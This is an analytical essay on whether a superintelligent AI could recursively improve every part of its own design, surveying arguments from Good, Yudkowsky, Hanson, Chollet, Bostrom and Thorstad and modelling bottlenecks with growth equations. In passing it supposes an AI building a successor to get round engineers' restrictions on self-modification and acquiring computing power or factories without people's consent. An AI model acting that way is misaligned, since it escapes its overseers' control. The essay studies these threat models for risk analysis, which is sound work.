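# Whether a superintelligent AI could improve every part of its own design

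## What the premise says

Many analyses of catastrophic risk from AI assume that a superintelligent AI could improve every component of its own design. Whether this is true determines how fast, how far and how visibly an AI could outgrow the people overseeing it. If every component can be improved, no single part has to hold back the rest, and no remaining piece of the human design limits how far the AI can improve. Outsiders can watch and interrupt the growth of a system that must wait for a new chip factory or for engineers to approve each change, but they might not be able to if the system needs nobody's help.

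Superintelligence here means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, including AI research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the road from human-level AI (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited future technology, they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Both definitions compare the AI with people, and neither requires it to be able to do everything. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

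Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each improvement to an AI makes it, or its successor, better at producing the next improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) describes the requirement as getting "better at getting better". He counts an AI that engineers a faster kind of memory as meeting this requirement, but not one that only buys more memory.

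Yampolskiy sorted self-improving software into three levels. Self-modification changes a program without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes a program but keeps its basic algorithm. For example, a genetic algorithm breeds and selects candidate solutions against a fixed measure of success, and the easy gains soon run out. Recursive self-improvement repeatedly replaces the algorithm with a different one, and each version is better at designing the next. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

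Yampolskiy also distinguished between two ways of finding improvements. A system could search through all possible programs up to some length, which is sure to succeed if a better program exists among them but takes an impossible amount of computation. Or it could use scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. He considered the fundamental open problem of the field to be whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself. He also asked whether such software must be able to modify *any* part of its source code, or whether some parts, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must pass unchanged from generation to generation, like the stretches of DNA that many species share. The premise is that no part has to stay fixed.

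### The seven components

"Every component" needs a list. The one below includes what produces an AI system as well as what runs when someone uses it.

- Weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A model solves practice problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains on them.
- Architecture and learning method, meaning the layout of the network and the rule that adjusts its weights. An automated search finds a layout that learns more from the same computing power.
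- Training data. A model spends extra computing time on hard questions, and its best answers go into the training set of the next model.
- Scaffold, the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent. A coding agent rewrites the program that decides which tools it calls and when.
- Evaluator, the test, reward or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. An AI finds that weak candidates pass its test suite and adds harder problems.
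- Hardware. An AI designs a chip circuit that does the same arithmetic with less energy.
- Goals, the outcomes that the system works towards. An AI swaps a crude objective, such as a high score on one task, for another that it prefers.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term *mutable scope* for the range of things a system may modify, from its outputs up to its parameters, evaluators and update procedures. The premise is that a superintelligent AI's mutable scope includes every part of its own design.

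The evaluator and the goals fit the list awkwardly. Engineers can agree on what makes a chip better, but it is less clear what makes an evaluator or a goal better. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that improvement always presupposes some evaluator. A system that rewrites its evaluator therefore needs another standard to judge the rewrite. Even an ordinary change can raise this difficulty on a small scale. Yampolskiy asked how to rank two programs when one plays better chess and the other better poker. "Improving" an evaluator or a goal has no settled meaning until someone specifies the standard, and the premise is usually stated without one.

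### Access, competence and returns

The premise combines three claims that need separate support. *Access* is the claim that the system has access to every part of its design, so it can read and change its weights, alter its reward, and have new chips made. *Competence* is the claim that it can find a better version of any component. *Returns* is the claim that these gains make the system better at improving itself, so that later rounds benefit from earlier ones.

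Access to a design does not guarantee the competence to improve it. Yampolskiy observed that programmers already have their own source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence, let alone how to write a better version. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could build the experiments but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again. They had access to the whole research process but lacked the skill for parts of it. The study does not count against the premise, since nobody thinks the agents of mid-2026 were superintelligent,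 but it illustrates the gap between access and competence.

A superintelligent AI would, almost by definition, outperform whole research fields, so it could presumably improve whatever those fields can improve. But outperforming humans doesn't show whether it could also improve components that no human team knows how to improve. Yampolskiy's candidate for such a component is a test for intelligence above the tester's own level, which he called an unsolved problem.

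Competence also doesn't give a model access. A model might know exactly how to improve its own training method while its developer keeps it away from the computers that do the training. People can make the claim about access false more directly than they can the other two claims.

Yampolskiy's example of competence without returns is the supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it rewrote its own source code, it might become 20 percent more efficient. A second pass might add 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gain would fall to zero. With these illustrative figures, the whole recursion yields a one-time gain of roughly 24 percent (1.20 × 1.03 ≈ 1.24). The gains probably stop because a faster compiler applies the same optimizations sooner but hasn't learned any new ones.

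J. Storrs Hall, an AI theorist, made a similar point about minds in 2007. If people can eventually build an AI equal to a human, that AI could build another at the same level, but it would not follow that either the people or the AI could keep improving themselves without limit. The philosopher David Chalmers used the name *proportionality thesis* for a strong version of the returns claim, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers's argument that a slightly better AI would lead to superintelligence assumes this thesis. How large the returns must be before growth sustains itself is a separate, mathematical question.

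### What counts as the self

The meaning of "its own design" also depends on where the system ends. In the most literal sense, the self is one program that rewrites itself. The purest case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as a machine that can rewrite any part of its code once it proves that the change is beneficial. Yampolskiy questioned what "self" means even in this sense, since hardly any of the original code survives after enough rewrites. He suggested reading the initials RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" and thinking of a system that builds a different system to pursue the same goals.

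In a second sense, an AI designs or trains a successor and may itself stay unchanged. The software developer Willison (2026) uses the term for AI systems that help train their successors. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the "easy" kind and self-rewriting the "hard" kind, and claims that only the easy kind risks misalignment, meaning an AI with goals its maker did not intend. That claim seems hasty, because a program that rewrites itself can also change its goals, which is why Yampolskiy worried about whether self-modifying software would keep them.

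The "self" that improves can also be a whole laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes recursive improvement spread across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with no program that rewrites itself. The paper distinguishes three possibilities: AI can assist research, better AI can strengthen that assistance, and the research process can become autonomous enough to keep improving with little human direction. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Yampolskiy called improvement by mixed teams of humans and AIs "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word while the scientists themselves stayed unenhanced. Genewein and colleagues dismiss this concern because they use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

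What the premise claims depends on what counts as the AI's "self". If the self is a single program, chips belong to its surroundings, and "every component" could mean little more than code and weights. If the self is a laboratory, its components include the chips and the staff, so improving every component includes improving or replacing people. An argument that supports the premise for a program is therefore not enough to support it for a laboratory.

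### From Good's machine to AI-run research

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, extended the idea from machines that design other machines to a machine that improves its own design, which he called a "seed AI".

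The term "seed AI" was in use by November 1999, though histories usually date it to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001. In a mailing-list message that month, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands and can rewrite its own source code and architecture. It redesigns itself, then does so again with its new intelligence, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes able to create nanotechnology. It therefore does not redesign its hardware in the early rounds.

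The premise included the AI's goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, advised designers of safe AI to assume the AI would understand its own goal system and "can perform arbitrary manipulations" on it. He presented this as engineering caution and compared it to designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, so a reader can easily confuse his caution with his forecast.

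People were discussing partial access almost as early. In a message that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted in a reply, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated the human brain's way of changing itself as a separate case, in which the basic rules for learning and representing knowledge stay fixed.

Once language models could write useful code, the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) shifted from a program that edits itself towards AI that carries out AI research. Genewein and colleagues define RSI as AI facilitating its own research and development. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase became popular on social media after the AI company Anthropic reported how much of its code its model Claude was writing. By 2026 the term had also reached finance. In Efrati's report for The Information, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer calls RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the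 industry's spending. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, care about RSI because they want to forecast how capable AI will become and whether progress will accelerate.

### Definitions that disagree

Papers from 2026 still define recursive self-improvement differently. An agent might rewrite its own scaffold, keep the edits that raise its score on a fixed set of tests, and then start another round. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) would count this as recursive self-improvement, because the AI takes part in modifying itself, retains the changes and uses the revised system afterwards. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is stricter and requires a retained change to alter how the next improvement comes about. Under that definition, the agent qualifies only if the edited scaffold does the next round of editing.

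In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu and colleagues (2026) require gains to strengthen the capacity for later gains, and they say that repeated optimisation alone does not establish this. One would have to show that the agent is a better editor in round ten than it was in round one. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the agent does not qualify at all, because its tests are fixed. They call this "bounded self-refinement", whereas open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. They place nearly all the work they surveyed in the bounded category.

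Researchers also disagree about whether self-improvement has already begun. Genewein and colleagues think weak, non-autonomous loops are arguably running now, for instance when researchers use AI to write research code. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), says AI-written code doesn't count as real self-improvement, since people still choose which code to improve and check the results. The two sides differ on what counts as self-improvement, so they could disagree even if they agreed on every fact about a laboratory.

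None of these definitions requires that every component can be changed. The version Chen and colleagues call open-ended comes closest because it includes changes to the evaluator, but even that could run for years on chips designed by people. So an announcement that recursive self-improvement has started may be correct without settling whether a superintelligent AI could improve every part of its own design.

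## Arguments that every part of a design can be improved

Nobody has a superintelligent AI to experiment on, so the case for the premise rests mainly on general arguments, some more than sixty years old. Most of the people who made them were arguing for a slightly different claim, that AI capability would rise explosively once AIs started designing AIs. Their arguments support access, competence and returns to very different degrees.

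### Good's inference

The oldest argument comes from I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, assumes that the machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded from these premises that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

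The argument so far shows only that the machine is a better designer than any person. It needs no theory of how the AI works, and it applies to any component whose design is intellectual work, such as a learning rule or the layout of a chip.

One weakness of Good's argument is that it compares the machine with individuals. Thousands of people contribute to a modern chip or language model, so a machine could outperform every individual engineer and still fall short of the group that built it. Stricter definitions of superintelligence remove this weakness. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require an AI to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and such an AI would probably be better at design than whole industries.

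The step from a better designer to a better design is harder to repair, because sometimes hardly any better design exists. Mathematicians have proved that any method of sorting a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than 18.96 million, so a superintelligence could reduce the worst case by about 2.4 percent at most. If an AI uses merge sort in its scaffold, it has a component that it can barely improve in this respect, so the premise is too strong if taken literally. A more charitable reading is that the AI can improve every component that has room for improvement, and then a lot depends on how much room there is.

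A better design might also exist but cost too much to find. Good only guessed about the cost, calling it "fairly probable" that once people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would buy ultraintelligence. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. (*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) defends a modern doubt about motive.) Good didn't think the refusal would matter much, since the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". This assumes that someone would supply the equipment.

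In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated Good's claim as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much capability an AI gains by applying its existing capability to its own design. He called this an open problem, whereas Good had written that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

### Turning an ability on its own source

Another reason Yudkowsky expected large returns is that an AI could use its abilities to change the code and weights that produce them. Any gain in design skill would then help with the next round of design. By contrast, humans invented farming, science and computers but did not use them to redesign the brain, so each generation starts with much the same brain as its ancestors.

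Yudkowsky thought that a self-improvement loop would almost always either fizzle out or explode. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, quotes him calling the gradual alternative an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole". Gradual growth seems possible under a wider range of conditions than he suggested. For example, if the speed of improvement rises with the square root of capability, capability grows with the square of time, without flattening out or exploding. Many similar growth laws also avoid both outcomes.

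The economist Robin Hanson doubted the argument on historical grounds. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated it in late 2008. Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools sometimes go through such "storms" of mutual improvement. But he thought the storms usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

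Hanson argued that an early lead in self-improving tools is not enough to outpace everyone else, and his real-life example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a team that did so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better if it could have traveled through time to see modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. By the same reasoning, an AI that found a few brilliant changes to its own architecture would still lack most of the insights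 that a good system needs.

Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure largely on a lack of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. A better text editor doesn't make its user much smarter. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the concept, and he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Engelbart's story is weaker evidence against the premise than it first appears, because his laboratory improved only part of itself. Its most important component, the researchers' brains, never changed. Hanson's point about small insights still applies, since even an AI that can rewrite all of itself has to find those insights. It could replace much human tinkering with computing power by running many copies of itself as a community of toolmakers. But some insights come only from watching how a chip factory or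 a million users behave, and the AI could gather those only as fast as the factory runs and the users act.

Much of the debate was also about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. That is a separate question, because the premise could be true of every leading AI at once, without any of them pulling ahead.

### Is there a threshold for unlimited improvement?

Neither Good nor Yudkowsky showed that improvement would continue indefinitely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, drew an analogy with the theory of computation. Any computer above a very low level of complexity is universal, meaning it can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers of the time thought there was not, and called the idea the "bootstrap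 fallacy".

People who doubted that an AI could improve every part of its design had evidence. Every animal that learns seems to have a limit on what it can learn, and a chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long it tries. Self-improving programs had also reached limits. The most famous, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, appeared to work well at first and then stopped making progress. There was also a theoretical reason for doubt, which is that a learner gets its speed from built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find, so fast learners tend to be narrow.

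Hall nevertheless thought that a threshold exists. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method of prediction that finds any regularity in its data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to rule out better and better approximations, so Hall did not expect a theorem to establish a fixed limit. Evolution also works by search, and if every search eventually stopped finding improvements, life should not have developed beyond single cells.

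Hall found the scientific community the most convincing case. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become set in their ways, but the community keeps replacing its assumptions, and he saw no upper bound on what it could learn. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates a scientific community, so if Hall is right, the threshold is no higher than human-level intelligence.

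The analogy with computers is suggestive at best. Mathematicians have proved that universal computers exist, whereas the evidence for universal learners is a few centuries of science, which can't show that science will never stall. A universal learner might also be very slow, able to learn anything but needing a million years for its next step. Nor would speed make a system universal. Hall estimates that ten years of hardware progress would let human-level software run a thousand times faster and read a book in a second, but speed alone would not let it understand anything that people never could.

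The scientific community is also a poor example for defending the premise, because scientists did all this with brains they could not redesign. If the community can improve without limit, then unlimited improvement doesn't require improving every component.

In the forum discussion *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy*, one commenter distinguished two things that the word "universal" conflates. The first, roughly access, is how deep a layer the system can reach, from source code through logic gates to production processes and physics. The second, roughly competence, is how sophisticated its optimisation is. A universal learner that could change only its source code would have enormous competence but very little access.

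Hall expected any takeoff to be fairly slow, because it would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. But a superintelligence, as defined here, already equals or exceeds a research community, so this requirement delays its arrival more than it limits what it could do afterwards. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming has turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

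### Building a successor instead

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own source code. Modern AI models don't fit this description well. Training produces billions or trillions of weights without labels or a clear division into modules, and a model has no obvious way to read its own weights and find a flaw. Some sceptics have concluded that recursive self-improvement, at least in its original sense, hardly applies to such systems.

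Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, replied to the objection before it became common. In a July 2015 forum post, *Self-improvement without self-modification*, he argued that a system can become more capable without editing its own code, for instance by creating sub-agents. A model that is bad at long multiplication can write a calculator program and call it. Similarly, a model that can't understand its weights can write a better training program and use it to produce a successor.

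For years, human engineers have built each generation of language models without being able to read the weights of the previous one, so opacity cannot be an absolute barrier to improvement. Building a new system also gets around some deliberate restrictions. If engineers gave a system a strong aversion to changing its own machine code, the system could leave that code alone and build a separate, better system.

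Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI building its successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that "we are not there yet."

Armstrong's reply works against the opacity objection, but training a successor requires more than editing weights does. Editing requires access to a file, while training requires a great deal of computing power, training data, and an evaluator that can tell whether the successor is better. The model may also have reason to worry that the successor won't share its goals. Training also suits some components better than others, since an AI can use it to replace weights it doesn't understand but not to get a new chip factory.

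### Chollet and the surroundings of intelligence

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for deep learning, attacked the whole line of thought in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked.)

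Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), argued that billions of human brains have come and gone without any of them designing an intelligence greater than itself. He took this as proof that a single brain can't do it. His argument exposes the weakness in Good's comparison with individuals, but it is weak evidence about what is possible. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the same reasoning would count against solving any problem that nobody has solved yet. Yudkowsky gave the example of Go, a board game that people had studied for centuries. No person could have reinvented its strategy alone and beaten the masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days of playing against itself.

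Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because the real world is far more orderly than a random draw from all possible worlds.

He illustrated this with coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for one bent coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. Within a few hundred tosses it does well on almost any coin, although it misses patterns a person would notice, such as strict alternation between heads and tails. So one method can be more general than another without being good at everything, and the idea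 of superintelligence requires only this.

Chollet's most relevant argument in the essay is that tuning an AI's "brain" would achieve little by itself, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agreed that problem-solving can be sped up, but said that tweaking one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

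Yudkowsky replied that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. He roughly guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but the researchers could do no new physics or biology experiments, progress in AI might speed up by a factor of 50, and that processors a thousand times faster would probably speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. With these estimates, he concedes quite a lot to Chollet. In the case of the researchers, 95 percent of the speed-up is lost because other things haven't sped up with them.

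The conveyor belt example is an argument against improving only one component. If anything, it makes the premise more important, since an AI that could improve everything would escape the problem. It counts against the premise only if some part of the AI's surroundings would stay out of reach of any AI, however capable. Yudkowsky doubted that much would. He imagined an AI that could design proteins, build its own biological machinery and so stop depending on most of the human economy. Such an AI could control far more of its surroundings, but it would still need someone to build its first machinery and would have to wait for it.

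Chollet's remaining evidence was the history of science. He argued that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He also claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, to which Yudkowsky thought world GDP was an obvious counterexample. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified agent. Another possible explanation is that the easy discoveries had already been made. If so, an AI would face the same difficulty however well it organised itself.

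### Compilers, recalcitrance and harder ideas

In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Suppose programmers write the source code for an excellent compiler but have only a poor compiler to translate it. The new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow. They then use it to translate its own source code and get a compiler that is also fast. Repeating this step improves nothing, because the compiler applies the same rules to the same source code. Yampolskiy's supercompiler, by contrast, gained a little more on its second pass.

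Chiang saw no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to raise someone's IQ to 350, or that someone with an IQ of 350 would know how to reach 400.

One reply to Chiang's compiler analogy is that a compiler can't invent new ways to optimise programs, whereas a superintelligence presumably could. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't improve itself, though it does illustrate how a system could be able to improve itself and still gain little from doing so. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* offers a different reply. It accepts that returns diminish at each level of a system, from the hardware to the master algorithm, but counts about 30 sublevels and proposes that their gains could multiply. If each sublevel offered a single gain of 20 percent, to take a purely illustrative figure, the total would be 1.2³⁰, or roughly a 240-fold improvement,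 even if no gain made the next one easier. It therefore matters whether an AI can improve every part of its design or only a few. But the gains don't multiply if one slow level limits the others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula for comparing such cases in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. When an AI does its own design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, growth is only linear. Chiang's compiler can't improve itself any further after one useful round, so its recalcitrance is infinite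 from then on.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the AI initially contributes as much design effort as everyone else combined, the others' effort stays constant while the AI's grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. With *I* starting at 1, the equation is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*), where *k* sets the timescale. The assumption about recalcitrance means that every doubling of intelligence takes the same total effort.

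The philosopher David Thorstad thinks assumptions of this kind need far more support than anyone has given them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he warned against extrapolating rapid growth, citing a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. He also argued that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and capital.

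The chip figures count against Bostrom's scenario, in which the effort per doubling never rises, but they don't show that self-improvement would slow down. An eighteenfold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. If AI design gets harder at the same rate, and an AI twice as intelligent supplies twice as much design effort, each doubling would take only 57 percent as long as the previous one (1.14 ÷ 2). Progress would then accelerate despite the diminishing returns.

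Thorstad's critics have also argued that in many coherent models, the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2023 that economic growth can accelerate in this way even if returns to research diminish strongly, provided that AI can do most useful work and that the proceeds pay for more AI. Both conditions are demanding. The chip industry needed more capital as well as more researchers, and a system that is twice as intelligent may not get twice as much design work done.

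Thorstad argues that diminishing returns put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, and that the leading arguments don't meet it. He doesn't claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he thinks Chalmers conflated intelligence with the ability to design AI. He finds many of Bostrom's examples plausible as descriptions of rapid improvement, but thinks they give no evidence that it will happen. Chalmers himself thought the most promising way to resist his argument was to question his proportionality thesis, and expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of 27 commentators had focused on it.

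Thorstad seems right about the burden of proof for any particular growth rate. But he is arguing against rapid, sustained growth, and an AI could improve every part of its design at a modest pace without contradicting anything he says.

### What remains of access, competence and returns

These arguments best support the claim that a superintelligent AI would be competent to improve its components, at least those that human researchers already know how to improve. The exceptions are components already close to a mathematical limit, and perhaps goals and evaluators, because none of the arguments provides a standard for what would make them better.

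Access depends on the AI's situation more than on its intelligence. Armstrong showed that an AI doesn't need to understand or edit its own weights, but it still needs computers to train a successor and factories to make new chips. People might provide these willingly, or the AI might find a way to get them.

The returns claim has the weakest support, and more historical examples probably wouldn't help much. Engelbart's team and the scientific community improved their tools and knowledge but kept the same brains, and Chiang's compiler never changes its own rules. A superintelligent AI might be able to change the important parts that stayed fixed in these cases, so slow progress in such systems is poor evidence that an AI would also be slow. Their successes are equally poor evidence that changing the fixed parts would bring large gains, since nobody has yet seen what happens when those parts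 change too.

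## What follows if only some parts can be improved

An AI that can improve nine tenths of its own design might get far less than nine tenths of the benefit, or almost all of it, depending on how the parts work together. Fairly simple mathematics is enough to tell these cases apart.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues study when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They start from a standard model of innovation and add one feedback loop at a time.

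### How improvements feed back

Their model is a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a farm's harvest has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to fertiliser, 1 percent more fertiliser produces about 0.5 percent more grain.

The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. The time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure *A* rose 700-fold.

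Researchers raise *A* by finding better algorithms. Their past discoveries can speed up this work by providing better tools, or slow it by using up the easy ideas. Let *p* be the net effect, so that when *A* is 1 percent higher, the same researchers add to it *p* percent faster. If *p* were above 1, the percentage growth rate of *A* would rise even with a fixed number of researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *p* is well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms also estimate that it is below 1.

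AI adds another route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in *A* raises capabilities, *C*, by *r* percent, and that a 1 percent rise in *C* makes algorithmic progress *q* percent faster. Effects multiply along a route, so this loop contributes *q* × *r*. The effects of separate routes add up, so acceleration is self-sustaining if

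*p* + *qr* > 1

The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is the amount of progress divided by the level already reached. When *A* rises by 1 percent, the amount of progress has to rise by more than 1 percent for the growth rate to increase.

If the sum is below 1, growth slows and progress dwindles. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* take if the first takes a year.

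| *p* + *qr* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 272 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 0.5 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would occur within 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. No real system would reach infinity, because the elasticities would change first.

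If the sum is below 1, growth in *A* fizzles out when outside inputs stay constant. But AI companies add researchers and chips every year, so *A* can grow quickly for a long time even with a sum well below 1.

The condition also shows why Good's inference has a gap. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and progress peters out, even if AIs do all the research. If *q* is 0.9, the sum is 1.12 and progress accelerates, even if people still do some of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. That is possible, but automation alone doesn't guarantee it.

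### One algorithm out of two

So far *A* has been a single number, as if AI could improve all the algorithms at once. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system with two sub-algorithms, of which AI helps to improve only one. If training needs both processes and their computing costs add up, then

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Each fraction on the right is the cost of one process. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 1, each process costs one unit and the total is 2.

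| Gain in *A*₁ | Gain in *A*₂ | Total cost | Gain in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.82-fold |
| none | 100-fold | 1.01 | 1.98-fold |
| none | without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 2-fold |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 0.2 | 10-fold |

Doubling the efficiency of both processes is therefore worth more than any improvement to one of them, however large.

Suppose the parts AI can't improve account for a share *s* of the resources a system originally uses. If AI makes everything else *n* times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as efficient. This factor can never exceed 1/*s*, however large *n* is. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. If *s* is 5 percent, for example, the system can become at most 20 times as efficient.

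In that example, a hundredfold gain in the other 95 percent makes the whole system 16.8 times as efficient. The neglected 5 percent then accounts for 84 percent of the resources the system still uses. Another tenfold gain in the rest would raise overall efficiency by only 17 percent, while halving the resources used by the neglected part would raise it by 72 percent.

The same formula applies to time. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who think a thousand times faster would produce a 50-fold speed-up, which is roughly what the formula gives if about 2 percent of the work stays at its old speed.

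The neglected part also weakens the feedback loop. When the two processes cost the same, a 1 percent gain in *A*₂ raises *A* by about 0.5 percent. After *A*₂ has improved tenfold, another 1 percent gain raises *A* by only 0.09 percent, and after it has improved a hundredfold, by 0.01 percent. Further work on *A*₂ then adds almost nothing to AI's capability, so AI hardly gets better at that work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

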